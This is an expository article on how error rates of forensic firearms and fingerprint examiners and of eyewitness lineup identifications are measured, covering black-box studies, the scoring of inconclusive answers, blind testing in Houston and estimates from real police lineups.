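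Guyll and colleagues gave 228 examiners cartridge cases from guns that had circulated among the public. In 1,811 comparisons, the examiners made five false identifications and one false elimination, and no examiner made more than one error. They gave 382 inconclusive answers.

Examiners made identifications about 168 times as often for pairs from the same gun as for pairs from different guns. Guyll and colleagues say that a juror who is initially unbiased, and so starts from even odds, can take such a ratio as the odds of a match. Rosenblum, Chin and colleagues (2024) reject this advice in *Misuse of statistical method results in highly biased interpretation of forensic evidence*. A juror who starts from even odds assumes a 50% chance that the suspect's gun is the right one before hearing the examiner, and an identification raises that chance to 99.4%. If only one in 100 of the guns that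 examiners test is the right one, an identification raises the chance from 1% to about 63%.

*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, 2024), known as the Bullet Black Box Study, reports the results of 3,156 comparisons by 49 examiners. Some of the bullets were damaged, and some comparisons were between two crime-scene bullets with no gun to test. Two examiners made more than half of the false identifications. Almost all the false exclusions came from comparisons of different types of ammunition fired from the same gun.

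*Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (Bullet Black Box Working Group, 2025), a review by a group made up mostly of firearms examiners, warns that quoting one overall error rate from the study is likely to mislead. The results varied with the model of gun, the ammunition, the condition of the bullet and the examiner. For example, examiners gave far more inconclusive answers on bullets from older Glock 17 pistols, whose rounded barrel grooves mark bullets poorly, than on bullets from other guns. An overall rate therefore depends on how many Glock bullets the researchers included. A laboratory that sees a different mixture of guns should expect different results, even if its examiners are equally skilled.

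### How to score an inconclusive answer

Every pair in these studies either matches or doesn't, so "inconclusive" is never the true answer, though it may be the best answer the evidence allows. Researchers can count inconclusive answers as correct, leave them out, or count them as wrong. If counted as correct, they stay in the total but never add to the errors.

In the FBI–Ames study, examiners judged 2,842 usable sets of non-matching bullets. They declared 20 identifications and 961 eliminations, and called the remaining 1,861 inconclusive. If the inconclusive answers count as correct, the error rate is 0.7% (20 of 2,842). If they are left out, it is 2.0% (20 of 981), and if they count as wrong, it is 66.2% (1,881 of 2,842). The table gives the same calculations for the matching bullets and for Guyll and colleagues' cartridge cases.

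| Inconclusive answers | FBI–Ames bullets, non-matching | FBI–Ames bullets, matching | Guyll and colleagues, non-matching | Guyll and colleagues, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Left out | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Counted as wrong | 66.2% | 23.4% | 36.4% | 6.6% |

Guyll and colleagues prefer to report how often examiners are right as well as how often they are wrong. When examiners gave a conclusive answer, it was correct for 99.9% of matching pairs and 99.1% of non-matching pairs. Including inconclusive answers in the totals lowers these figures to 93.4% and 63.5%. The second figure falls much further because examiners gave inconclusive answers for 36% of non-matching pairs but only 6% of matching pairs.

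The rule for counting inconclusive answers matters less when they are rarer. In a study of handwriting examiners, leaving them out of the calculation raises the false positive rate only from 3.1% to 3.6% (Kukucka, 2022, *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*).

Monson and colleagues argue that an inconclusive answer can't be an error, because it makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet. Bullets hit bone and walls, cartridge cases corrode, and some guns leave few marks. The justice system should want examiners to say when they can't tell from such evidence, since a guess could convict an innocent person. On this view, inconclusive answers are harmless and shouldn't be counted together with false identifications.

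Critics reply that answering "inconclusive" lets examiners avoid the comparisons they would get wrong. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, point out that doing so on every hard question can only lower the reported error rate or leave it unchanged. They recommend a procedure that the US Food and Drug Administration uses for medical tests, which counts every inconclusive answer first as an identification and then as an elimination to give an upper and a lower limit. For cartridge cases in the FBI–Ames study, the false positive rate lies between 0.9% and about 51%. The gap shows how much the low figure depends on examiners' freedom not to answer, though the upper limit is not a realistic estimate of how often they would accuse the wrong person.

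Collaborative Testing Services, a company that tests forensic examiners, counted inconclusive answers as errors until about 1998. It seems to have changed this rule partly because error rates in firearms comparison were high, according to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2023).

A compromise is to ask a panel of experts which pairs contain enough information for a conclusion, and to count an inconclusive answer as wrong only on those pairs. But this makes the answer key depend on human judgment again. Guyll and colleagues note that such a panel could mark an examiner wrong for correctly identifying a gun, if the panel thought the evidence was insufficient. The panel could also be wrong about the match itself. Monson and colleagues cite a palm-print study in which examiners made 45 identifications where the consensus was exclusion, and the consensus was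 wrong in 36 of them.

Examiners sometimes answer "inconclusive" for reasons other than poor evidence. Some laboratories forbid them to rule out a gun based on fine scratches alone, and 7% of the examiners in the FBI–Ames study worked under such a policy. In the Bullet Black Box Study, 18 of the 49 participants never ruled out a bullet from another gun of the same make and model, even though their laboratories allowed it. For these examiners, "inconclusive" could mean either that a bullet was too damaged to read or that it looked clearly different. In Guyll and colleagues' data, inconclusive answers were about 5.5 times as common for pairs from different guns as for pairs from the same gun. An inconclusive answer is therefore evidence in the suspect's favour, and Guyll and colleagues recommend that prosecutors disclose it to the defence.

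The best way to count inconclusive answers depends on what the reader wants to know. To estimate how often examiners will implicate the owner of the wrong gun, it makes sense to divide false identifications by all non-matching comparisons, including the inconclusive ones. To estimate how often the method gives a useful answer, inconclusive answers have to count as failures. Leaving them out shows how often examiners are wrong when they give a definite answer.

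The 0.7% false positive rate applies to casework only if examiners are as cautious there as they were in the study, where they knew researchers were testing them. On 268 non-matching sets of bullets, they reported some agreement between the fine marks, but not enough to declare a match. If they had declared a match on a quarter of those sets, the false positive rate would have been 3.1%.

### Volunteers and missing answers

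Khan and Carriquiry report that every black-box study they know of used volunteers. Examiners who volunteer for a long and demanding test may be better than those who don't. Among 60 people whose CVs presented them as experts on firearms evidence in court cases, Khan and Carriquiry found that only 38% both belonged to the examiners' professional association and worked for a public employer. The plan for the FBI–Ames study required membership of the association and a job in an accredited public laboratory, so it would have excluded most of these witnesses.

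The researchers seem to have relaxed those conditions. Monson and colleagues say that membership was not required, and 18 of the 157 examiners who answered a question about accreditation said their laboratory had none. They acknowledge that the participants were a convenience sample, and that some volunteers dropped out when they saw how much work the study involved. The FBI–Noblis researchers had said a representative sample was not feasible because nobody has a list of all the fingerprint examiners in the United States. Khan and Carriquiry accept that the full population is hard to identify, but suggest that researchers could at least invite a random sample of professional association members.

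Many participants also leave comparisons unanswered. In the palm-print study, 328 examiners enrolled, but only 185 gave a decision on any non-matching pair, and those 185 gave decisions on 63% of the non-matching pairs assigned to them. These gaps may bias the measured error rates, because examiners who worked outside the United States or in unaccredited laboratories, two groups with higher error rates, were more likely to leave over half of the test blank. The evidence that these groups left more blank is weak, with p-values of 4.9% and 3.1%.

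Missing responses are a smaller problem in the 2025 fingerprint study. To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that some participants did not finish. About 9% of the 15,600 responses expected from the 156 examiners are missing.

Khan and Carriquiry used a simulation to show how much missing answers could matter. In it, 173 examiners each made 20 non-matching comparisons, and ten of the examiners were much more error-prone than the rest. Khan and Carriquiry then removed about 18% of the answers, their estimate of the smallest share missing for non-matching bullets in the first stage of the FBI–Ames study. When the missing answers included 87% of the errors, the false positive rate among the remaining answers was 0.7%, the same as in the real study. The rate across all the comparisons was 3.6%.

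Khan and Carriquiry's simulation shows that a low reported error rate can hide a rate five times as high, but it probably doesn't show that this happened in the FBI–Ames study. They say the simulation is only an illustration, and it doesn't fit the data that the FBI–Ames researchers later released. Every examiner who made a false identification had answered every comparison, and each of the others had answered either all of them or exactly half. That pattern looks more like people failing to return a whole packet of samples than people skipping the hard ones. Examiners who returned less may still have been less accurate than the rest, but the released data don't show whether they were, because they leave out the comparisons that nobody answered.

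### Easy comparisons and too few guns

*Bowling with Bumper Rails* (Gutierrez, 2024) argues that firearms examiners have achieved error rates below 2% only because most studies contain easy comparisons. Gutierrez is a law professor who previously challenged firearms evidence for a public defender's office. The article compares these studies with early evaluations of cancer tests, which made the tests look accurate by including only very sick and very healthy people. It cites four firearms studies in which false identifications made up 13.1%, 14.3%, 21.1% and 39.6% of the conclusive answers about non-matching pairs.

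These four studies don't show that examiners make errors at such rates in casework. In one of them, examiners saw only images of a single type of mark, and the researchers had chosen difficult cases. The error rate also depends on which answers are counted. Another of the four, a 2022 study by Best and Gardner, tested 44 examiners on bullets from ten barrels made one after another. Monson and colleagues list what appears to be the same study with a false positive rate of 0.46%. If that is a share of all 660 comparisons, there were three errors. Three errors can be 13.1% or more of the conclusive answers about non-matching pairs only if there were at most 22 such answers. So the study could support Gutierrez's claim that examiners struggle with hard comparisons, or the examiners' claim that they nearly always recognise when they shouldn't give a conclusive answer.

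Monson and colleagues reply that they designed their study to be hard, so its error rates may be an upper limit for casework. The 1,861 inconclusive answers do suggest that the samples were difficult. But the researchers used only three makes of gun and fired the bullets under controlled conditions, whereas a bullet from a crime scene may have broken up. The study could therefore be harder than the average case and still leave out the kind of evidence that causes most mistakes.

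Cuellar and colleagues, who are statisticians, reviewed 28 firearms studies and concluded that none of them can establish the validity of the field. They object, among other things, that none of the studies' researchers calculated in advance how many examiners and guns they needed, and that the published margins of error don't account for differences between guns. In the FBI–Ames study, for example, examiners eliminated between 26% and 86% of non-matching cartridge cases, depending on which of 27 pistols of the same model was involved.

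Monson and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 1.6% for false identifications of cartridge cases, which allows for differences between examiners but not between guns. Cuellar and colleagues calculate that an interval allowing for both would extend to at least 18%. If some pairs of guns always fooled examiners and the others never did, thousands of comparisons would be no more informative than one comparison for each separate pair. The study used 37 guns for cartridge cases, which make 18 pairs with no gun in common. Even if none of those 18 pairs fooled anyone, the true share of misleading pairs could be as high as 18%.

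That is a worst case, and the truth is probably milder. A few examiners made most of the errors, which would be surprising if certain guns led everyone to make errors. Monson and colleagues also think differences between examiners probably matter more than differences between guns. But the calculation does show that making many comparisons can't make up for using few guns.

The Bullet Black Box Working Group agrees with several of these criticisms. It says volunteers may not represent the profession and its study was too small to give precise rates. Unlike Cuellar and colleagues, it thinks the results are still useful for learning which comparisons are difficult and for improving training.

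The group also notes that studies like this test examiners working alone, whereas laboratories have safeguards such as a second opinion. No second examiner repeated a false identification in the Bullet Black Box Study, so independent checks would probably catch most such errors. However, only 12% of participants said their laboratory always requires a check by a second examiner who doesn't know the first one's answer. Another 27% said it always requires a check by someone who does know, and the remaining 61% said it checks only some decisions. The working group unanimously recommended checking every decision.

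### An algorithm against the same examiners

Suppose a developer tests a bullet-comparison algorithm on the 2,842 non-matching sets from the FBI–Ames study. The algorithm is hypothetical, and it always answers either "match" or "no match". It declares 43 false matches, a false positive rate of 1.5%. Whether it beats the examiners depends on how the developer scores their inconclusive answers:

| Examiners' inconclusive answers | Examiners' error rate | Algorithm's error rate | Better performer |
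|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 0.7% | 1.5% | Examiners |
| Left out | 2.0% | 1.5% | Algorithm |
| Counted as wrong | 66.2% | 1.5% | Algorithm |

The developer could therefore advertise the algorithm as more accurate than trained examiners, and a critic could use the same data to say that it makes twice as many false identifications.

The comparison in the second row is unfair because it scores the algorithm on all 2,842 sets but the examiners on only the 981 they chose to answer. The developer could score both on those 981 sets. If those sets include only 5 of the algorithm's 43 errors, its error rate on them is 0.5%, much lower than the examiners'. If they include all 43, its error rate is 4.4%, higher than the examiners'.

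Letting the algorithm decline to answer too would be better. If it gives each set a similarity score, the developer can treat middle scores as inconclusive and widen the inconclusive range until the algorithm declines 1,861 sets, as the examiners did. The developer would also have to check how many true matches the algorithm still finds, because a program could avoid all false matches by never declaring a match. If the algorithm finds as many true matches as the examiners, it beats them under all three scoring rules when only 10 of its false matches remain and loses under all three when 30 remain.

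## Blind tests in casework and reviews of past cases

The examiners in the black-box studies knew they were being tested. Monson and colleagues say that US rules protecting research participants made this unavoidable in the FBI–Ames study. Knowing about a test can make a large difference. When the US Centers for Disease Control compared open and blind tests of medical laboratories, most laboratories had perfect scores on the open tests, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the blind ones. They had given the open tests to their most experienced staff, repeated the analysis, or sent the samples elsewhere for a second opinion. If firearms examiners also behave differently when they know about a test, the volunteer studies may be a poor human baseline for casework.

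### Mock cases in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center does most of its work for the city's police but operates independently of them. It began blind tests of its firearms examiners in December 2015. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 51 mock cases up to June 2021.

Staff from the laboratory's quality division, who don't examine the evidence, prepare the cases with the manager of the firearms section. They fire bullets from guns that the police are about to destroy or that belong to colleagues. If they use more than one gun, they mark the bullets and cartridge cases with ultraviolet ink, which the examiner can't see, so they can tell the items apart afterwards. They then package everything as the police would. According to CSAFE, a forensic statistics centre that hosted a webinar on the programme, technicians leave the package in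 the police property room with a police bar code, and police officers let their names be used on the request for analysis. The laboratory aims for about one mock case a month, or 5% of the section's output.

An examiner compares the items and a second examiner verifies the conclusions, usually knowing what the first one decided. The results therefore describe the laboratory's procedure, including its safeguards, and not examiners working alone as in the volunteer studies. The 11 examiners gave these answers:

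| Answer | Bullets, matching | Cartridge cases, matching | Bullets, non-matching | Cartridge cases, non-matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 83 | 184 | 0 | 0 |
| Elimination | 0 | 0 | 13 | 24 |
| Inconclusive | 109 | 10 | 59 | 47 |
| Total | 192 | 194 | 72 | 71 |

The examiners made no false identifications or false eliminations, but they called 82% of the non-matching bullet comparisons inconclusive. All 13 of their bullet eliminations relied on features fixed by the gun's design, not on fine scratches.

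Houston's examiners made no false identifications in 143 non-matching comparisons, which is encouraging, but a laboratory with a 2% false positive rate would still have about a 5% chance of such a result. Even that calculation assumes the comparisons were independent, which they weren't, because examiners often compared one bullet with several others, and all the comparisons came from 51 cases. The results can't show whether Houston's examiners are more or less accurate than the FBI–Ames volunteers, who wrongly matched 0.7% of non-matching bullet sets.

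Neuman and colleagues report that examiners reached the ground truth in 59.7% of comparisons. For 29 items, mostly fragments and bullet cores, this "ground truth" was the laboratory's advance judgement that examiners should answer "insufficient" or "unsuitable", whichever gun the items came from. Without these items, examiners gave the true answer in 57.5% of comparisons, but the rate was 69% for matching pairs and only 26% for non-matching ones. The article doesn't report the usual false positive rate and sensitivity, so readers have to work them out from its tables.

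In another 12 comparisons, the laboratory no longer knew which gun had fired the bullets, because nobody had marked them or the ink had rubbed off. The section manager compared them again, couldn't reach a conclusion either, and took this as support for the examiners' answer of "inconclusive". Neuman and colleagues left these comparisons out of the analysis, which was sensible, since a manager's agreement can't show which gun fired a bullet.

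The laboratory also counted an inconclusive answer as satisfactory if it was technically sound. In one case, the first examiner called two bullets inconclusive and the second correctly identified them as coming from the same gun. After discussing the distorted bullets, they agreed on "inconclusive", and the manager approved. That may still have been the more responsible answer, but the score does not show that the discussion replaced a correct identification with an inconclusive result.

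It is also hard to tell from the article how difficulty affected examiners' answers. Neuman and colleagues found almost the same share of inconclusive answers whether or not the laboratory had used two guns of the same design. CSAFE says examiners were inconclusive in 86% of comparisons involving two such guns. The figures probably differ because the article's same-design category also includes matching pairs from those cases. That category contains 278 comparisons, but the whole dataset has only 143 non-matching pairs.

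### When examiners recognise a test

Houston's examiners know that some of their cases are tests, and they try to spot them. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence*, a report on the dispute over the Houston data, describes a standing bet with the laboratory's head, Peter Stout. An examiner who correctly reports a test wins a gift card, and one who mistakes a real case for a test owes Stout a dollar. One examiner recognised a test because the gun smelled too old. Bullets are also hard to fake, because a bullet from a test tank looks cleaner than one that has passed through a person and hit a wall. Dutch police examiners recognised three of 21 mock cases in 2015 and 2016 because each of the three contained cartridge cases from more than one gun, which was unusual in their work.

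Neuman and colleagues wrote that their results came from examiners who were "truly blind". Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, later worked with Stout and others to examine the cases in which the blinding had failed. Their paper, *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), is named after people's tendency to act differently when they know they are being studied. Undark reports that three of the 11 examiners recognised mock samples, and that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they recognised one. If this is a relative increase, an inconclusive rate of 40% would rise to about 57%.

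An effect of that size could change the error rates from the volunteer studies. The FBI–Ames examiners called 1,861 of 2,842 non-matching bullet sets inconclusive. If the 43.5% figure applied to them, they would have called only 1,297 inconclusive in casework and given definite answers on the other 564. The false positive rate would stay at 0.7% if all 564 answers were correct eliminations, but would rise to 2.7% if a tenth were false identifications. The Houston data can't show which is closer to the truth, because examiners there made no false identifications.

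The 43.5% figure comes from very few people, and which examiners recognised a test was not randomised. Those who did may already have been more cautious, and the samples they recognised may have been unusual in ways that made them harder to compare. A stronger experiment would pick some mock cases at random, tell examiners that those were tests without disclosing the others, and compare the answers on the two groups.

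Undark describes another argument that examiners become more cautious in tests. In a survey by Scurich and colleagues, examiners' answers suggested that about 20% of casework is inconclusive, whereas the rate in studies has exceeded 50%. Houston's results don't fit this contrast well. Its examiners mostly didn't know they were being tested, yet they called 82% of non-matching bullet comparisons inconclusive, compared with 65% for the FBI–Ames volunteers. Houston had deliberately chosen difficult samples, so its results don't rule out extra caution in tests, but they do show how easily a difference in difficulty could be mistaken for an effect of being tested.

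Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist who has worked with Scurich, wrote in a letter to the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* that the Houston data refute "the validity of the entire enterprise of the black-box studies". Data from three examiners in one laboratory can't support such a broad claim. The volunteer studies still show what examiners can do when they know they are being tested, and which samples mislead them. But if the effect is real, it undermines the use of the studies' overall error rates to describe casework.

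Max Guyll, who led the cartridge-case study with 228 examiners, told Undark that several problems prevent firm conclusions from the Houston data, but he declined to give details on the record. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, said that the 2025 paper had quoted his testimony without important context, and that comparing one laboratory's tests with national studies was "comparing apples to oranges". Stout himself warned that the laboratory had designed the programme for quality control, and that its small group of examiners might not represent the roughly 900 he estimates work in the United States.

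Michael Peat, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the paper, told Undark that the journal had opened an investigation after people raised concerns about the paper. The investigation was still under way in March 2026, so the 43.5% figure is best treated as provisional.

### Errors in real cases

Past cases show errors made in ordinary work, with real evidence and consequences. In 2004, after the Madrid train bombings, Spanish police sent the FBI an image of a fingerprint from a bag of detonators. An FBI database search produced a list of candidates that included Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner identified the print as Mayfield's, and two colleagues agreed. The FBI arrested him, and an independent examiner appointed by the court also identified the print as his. Spanish police then traced the print to an Algerian man, and the FBI withdrew its identification and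 apologised.

The Mayfield case shows that several experienced examiners can agree on a false identification. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many comparably difficult identifications the FBI had made or how many of those were wrong. The error came to light because a second police force was working on the same print and found its true source, a check that most cases don't get. If examiners had made 1,000 similar identifications, one known error would mean only that at least 0.1% were wrong.

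Re-examining old evidence doesn't necessarily reveal an error either. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint* concerns a palm mark from a 2001 murder scene. A private company compared it with Joseph Webster's print in 2010 and reported no identification. In 2013, after DNA database searches had pointed to Webster and another man, the company obtained a better print from Webster and reported an identification. A jury convicted him in 2016. Examiners who later received the images without case information answered "inconclusive".

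This is not a known false identification, because nobody has independently established whose palm made the mark. The later examiners had worse images, and the commission's expert saw correspondence between the mark and Webster's print, though he selected different features when he looked at the same images again. The commission concluded that the original comparison would have benefited from a blind check, because the mark was difficult and the DNA results could have influenced the examiners.

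Even when everyone accepts that an error occurred, people draw different lessons from it, and a single mistake is compatible with both of the following views. In an opinion article for *Scientific American*, Scurich called the failures in a Rhode Island firearms case the predictable result of a system without safeguards against bias. Nichols Forensic Science Consulting's report on the state's crime laboratory, *Report of Findings RISCL* (2024), maintained that low error rates in published studies support examiners' ability to judge whether items came from the same gun.

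The FBI's review of microscopic hair comparison covered many more cases. Before DNA testing of hair became routine, examiners compared hairs under a microscope and testified about whether a hair could have come from the defendant. The FBI and the Justice Department reviewed old testimony with the Innocence Project and a defence lawyers' association. In April 2015 they announced that examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 (96%) of the 268 trials reviewed by then in which hair testimony had been used against a defendant.

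The 96% figure measures how often examiners made statements that went beyond the science, such as a claim that a hair came from the defendant to the exclusion of everyone else, not how often their matches were wrong. An examiner could overstate the evidence about a hair that really was the defendant's. The review also covered only cases in which examiners had linked a hair to a defendant, so it couldn't show how often they correctly excluded people. A developer whose hair-comparison program is wrong 10% of the time therefore couldn't use the 96% figure to claim that the program beats human examiners.

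DNA testing comes closer to measuring accuracy. PCAST described a 2002 study in which FBI scientists used DNA to check hair comparisons from past cases. In 9 of the 80 comparisons (11%) where examiners had found the hairs microscopically indistinguishable, DNA showed that the hairs came from different people. Here the total number of comparisons is known, and DNA provides a largely independent check on the examiners' conclusions. But the 11% is the share of declared associations that were wrong, not a false positive rate, and it covers only cases in which somebody had requested both tests.

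Studies of exonerations begin with wrongful convictions. Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, read 137 transcripts of trials in which forensic analysts testified for the prosecution against people whom DNA later cleared. They found invalid testimony in 82 (60%). As in the hair review, invalid testimony could mean an overstated conclusion rather than a false match. Many exonerations also involve mistaken eyewitnesses, so a forensic error may have been only one reason for the conviction.

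The 60% figure describes trials that ended in a proven wrongful conviction, and flawed testimony could be common in these even if it is rare in trials generally. Suppose researchers know of 50 exonerations that involved a false match. The known error rate would be one in 200 if examiners had declared matches in 10,000 trials, but one in 20,000 if they had declared matches in a million, and nobody has counted these trials. The 50 cases would also undercount the errors, because DNA can clear a prisoner only if suitable biological evidence survives. False exclusions are even less likely to appear in such a count, since a guilty person whom an examiner wrongly rules out may never go on trial.

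### What an error rate for casework would require

To state an error rate for its own casework, a laboratory needs many blind samples whose true source it has recorded securely. It also has to report results for matching and non-matching pairs separately, and say how many answers were inconclusive and how many samples the examiners recognised as tests. The people who mark the answers should have no stake in the results. In Houston, however, the manager of the firearms section helps decide whether an inconclusive answer is satisfactory.

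The samples must also resemble real cases in difficulty, or the laboratory must adjust for the difference. Suppose examiners wrongly match 4% of hard non-matching pairs and none of the easy ones. If half the non-matching pairs in the tests are hard, the measured false positive rate is 2%. If only a tenth of those in casework are hard, the casework rate is 0.4%. Houston prefers difficult samples, which is a good way to find weaknesses, but it would have to measure the difficulty of its real cases before making this adjustment.

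The number of tests needed is a bigger obstacle. If a laboratory sees no errors in n independent comparisons, it can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. It would need about 300 non-matching comparisons without a false identification to show that its false positive rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. One false identification would raise the 300 to about 475. Houston completed 143 non-matching comparisons in five and a half years, or 26 a year. At that pace, 300 would take more than 11 years and 3,000 would take about 115. Measuring a separate rate for each of the 11 examiners would take far longer.

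A laboratory can start such a programme without a large budget increase, as Houston did, but Houston already had a quality division, which many smaller laboratories lack. If mock cases make up 5% of a section's output and each takes as long as a real case, they use about half of one examiner's working time in a section of 11. Ten times as many tests would use the working time of more than five examiners.

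Laboratories could get an answer sooner by pooling their results. If all 900 examiners in Stout's estimate took mock cases at Houston's target rate, they would complete roughly 2,750 non-matching comparisons a year. The pooled error rate would describe the profession rather than any one laboratory, but it would be a much better human baseline than volunteers can provide. Neuman and colleagues also suggest using mock cases to assess new technology, so a comparison program could be tested on the same evidence. The coordination would need funding, and the statistician Alicia Carriquiry told Undark that federal funders cancelled grants for this kind of research in 2024.

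## Laboratory and field studies of eyewitnesses

A crime laboratory can test an examiner by slipping a mock case into their work, but police can't test a witness this way, who usually remembers one crime and has no record of earlier identifications. Researchers instead estimate witnesses' error rates by staging crimes, so that they know who the culprit is, or by studying real lineups and inferring the error rate from how often witnesses pick people who can't be guilty.

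### Staged crimes

In a staged-crime experiment, volunteers watch someone snatch a purse or rob a person at a cash machine, either live or on video. Later, each volunteer sees a lineup. Some lineups contain the culprit and several similar-looking fillers. In the others, another similar-looking person replaces the culprit. The volunteer picks someone or rejects the lineup, then rates their confidence. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) explains that some researchers designate one person in the culprit-absent lineup as the innocent suspect, while others count all the picks from that lineup and divide by the number of people in it.

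*Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) reanalysed an online experiment by Ayala, Smith and Wells with 6,230 participants. Among people who saw six photographs at once, 64% picked the culprit when he or she was present. When the culprit was absent, about 40% still picked somebody, so an innocent suspect had about a 7% risk of being picked. The risk was the same when people saw the photographs one at a time, but only 56% of them picked the culprit when present. Many researchers had believed that showing photographs one at a time protects innocent suspects better, and up to 30% of US police agencies that use photo lineups had switched to it.

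Participants saw the culprit from a simulated distance of 10 to 210 feet. At 10 feet, 33% of them picked a suspect with high confidence, but at 210 feet fewer than 3% did. Of the few confident picks at 210 feet, 89% were still correct, assuming that half the lineups contained the culprit. Wixted and Mickes conclude that most people know when they had a poor view and don't make a confident pick.

Lockamyeir and colleagues' experiment gave a less comforting result. They tested 3,762 people at distances of up to 20 metres, and Wixted and Mickes estimate that confident picks were 97% correct at 3 metres but only 63% correct at 20. The 63% figure is based on just 19 confident picks among 1,194 people, so a few careless volunteers could have produced it. Alternatively, some people may remain confident when they remember almost nothing.

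### Confidence and how police run the lineup

Early studies found correlations of 0 to 0.2 between witnesses' confidence and their accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A 1995 meta-analysis by Sporer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 among witnesses who picked someone. By convention, 0.3 is a medium effect and 0.5 a large one.

Wixted and Wells argue that even a correlation of 0.41 may understate how informative confidence is. Suppose half of all witnesses say they are 70% sure and exactly 70% of them are right, while the other half say they are 80% sure and exactly 80% of them are right. Confidence matches accuracy in both groups, yet the correlation between the two is only 0.12 because the groups' confidence hardly differs. A court needs to know how often witnesses with a given level of confidence are right, which a correlation doesn't measure.

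Confidence is also easy to change. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Steblay, Wells and Douglass found that a comment such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raised mistaken witnesses' confidence by about one standard deviation. If confidence ratings follow a bell curve, that moves an average witness above 84% of witnesses who heard no such comment. Witnesses who hear the comment also remember being surer at the time of the lineup than they were, and those who deny that it influenced them show the same effect.

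An officer can have this influence without saying anything so obvious. In a 2001 experiment, Garrioch and Brimacombe led some lineup administrators to believe, falsely, that the culprit was in a particular position. Witnesses who picked the person in that position were much more confident than witnesses whose administrator had no such belief. All the administrators thought they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses thought they had received none. This is the main reason for double-blind lineups, in which neither the witness nor the officer in charge knows who the suspect is.

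A lineup can also make the suspect stand out. Researchers check for this by giving the witness's description to people who never saw the crime and asking them to pick out the suspect. In a fair lineup of six, they should succeed about one time in six.

The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025) describes a case with several of these problems. Two witnesses to an attack on a 16-year-old described a man with a goatee. In the photo lineup, only two of the five fillers had any facial hair, and the suspect, Uriah Courtney, had the most conspicuous goatee. The officer knew that Courtney was the suspect. The victim called his photograph "most similar" and put her confidence at 60%, but at trial she said she was sure. Courtney spent eight years in prison before DNA tests excluded him.

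### Estimating errors in real lineups

Filler picks are the only picks that police know to be wrong, but researchers can use them to estimate how often witnesses pick innocent suspects. In a fair lineup, mistaken witnesses should pick an innocent suspect about as often as they pick any one filler. If each lineup has five fillers, there should be at most about one pick of an innocent suspect for every five filler picks. The true number is probably lower, because some filler picks come from lineups in which the suspect is guilty.

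Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups*, studied lineups that Houston's robbery detectives used in 2013. In 348 of them, the officer in charge didn't know who the suspect was, and the suspect was a stranger to the witness. Witnesses picked the suspect 114 times, a filler 104 times and nobody 130 times. If the lineups were fair, witnesses were as likely to pick an innocent suspect as any one of the five fillers. No more than about 21 of the suspect picks (a fifth of 104) would then be of innocent people, and at least about 82% would be correct.

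Wixted and colleagues used a simple model to turn this limit into an estimate. A witness recognises a guilty suspect with probability p. A witness who recognises nobody guesses with probability g, and the guess is equally likely to fall on any of the six people. If n lineups contain a guilty suspect and another n contain an innocent one, the expected numbers of suspect picks (S) and filler picks (F) are

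S = n × [p + (1 − p) × g/6] + n × g/6

F = n × (1 − p) × 5g/6 + n × 5g/6

With n = 174, the Houston counts give p = 0.54 and g = 0.49. Witnesses therefore picked about 14 innocent suspects (174 × 0.49/6) and 100 guilty ones, so 88% of their suspect picks were correct. In this model, a witness picks the suspect 57% of the time when the suspect is guilty and 8% of the time when the suspect is innocent.

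Witnesses also rated their confidence as high, medium or low. The table gives the estimates for each level and the lower limit found by dividing the number of filler picks by five.

| Confidence | Suspect picks | Filler picks | Lower limit on correct suspect picks | Estimate if half of suspects are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 71 | 17 | 95% | 97% |
| Medium | 28 | 33 | 76% | 87% |
| Low | 15 | 54 | 28% | 64% |
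| All | 114 | 104 | 82% | 88% |

These figures are based on small counts, but they agree well with the results from staged crimes. In the Ayala experiment, where the researchers knew who was guilty, about 97% of high-confidence suspect picks were correct.

The lower limits hold only if innocent suspects don't attract more picks than fillers do. Wixted and colleagues gave 30 of the Houston lineups to 49 people who hadn't seen the crimes. These people picked the suspect 18% of the time, close to the one in six expected by chance. This shows that the witnesses' descriptions didn't make the suspects stand out, but not whether innocent suspects resembled the culprits in ways nobody had described. Critics including Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that a witness may have seen the suspect's picture on social media, or police may have chosen a suspect who resembled a publicised photograph. If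 innocent suspects attracted twice as many picks as the average filler, the lower limit for all suspect picks would fall from 82% to about 64%.

Wixted and Mickes tested this objection with a model that allows innocent suspects to stand out, and found no sign that they did. They had first checked that the model could detect such a bias in simulations of up to 200,000 lineups, but with only 348 real lineups, it could easily miss a moderate bias.

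### How often a pick is right

The 88% estimate also assumes a base rate of 50%, meaning that half the suspects were guilty. The share of correct picks depends on the base rate, as it does for an examiner's declared matches. Suppose witnesses pick 60% of guilty suspects and 5% of innocent ones, and police hold 1,000 lineups. If half the suspects are guilty, witnesses pick 300 guilty people and 25 innocent ones, so 92% of picks are right. If only a tenth are guilty, witnesses pick 60 guilty people and 45 innocent ones, so 57% are right. The difference comes from the police, who suspect the right person less often in the second case.

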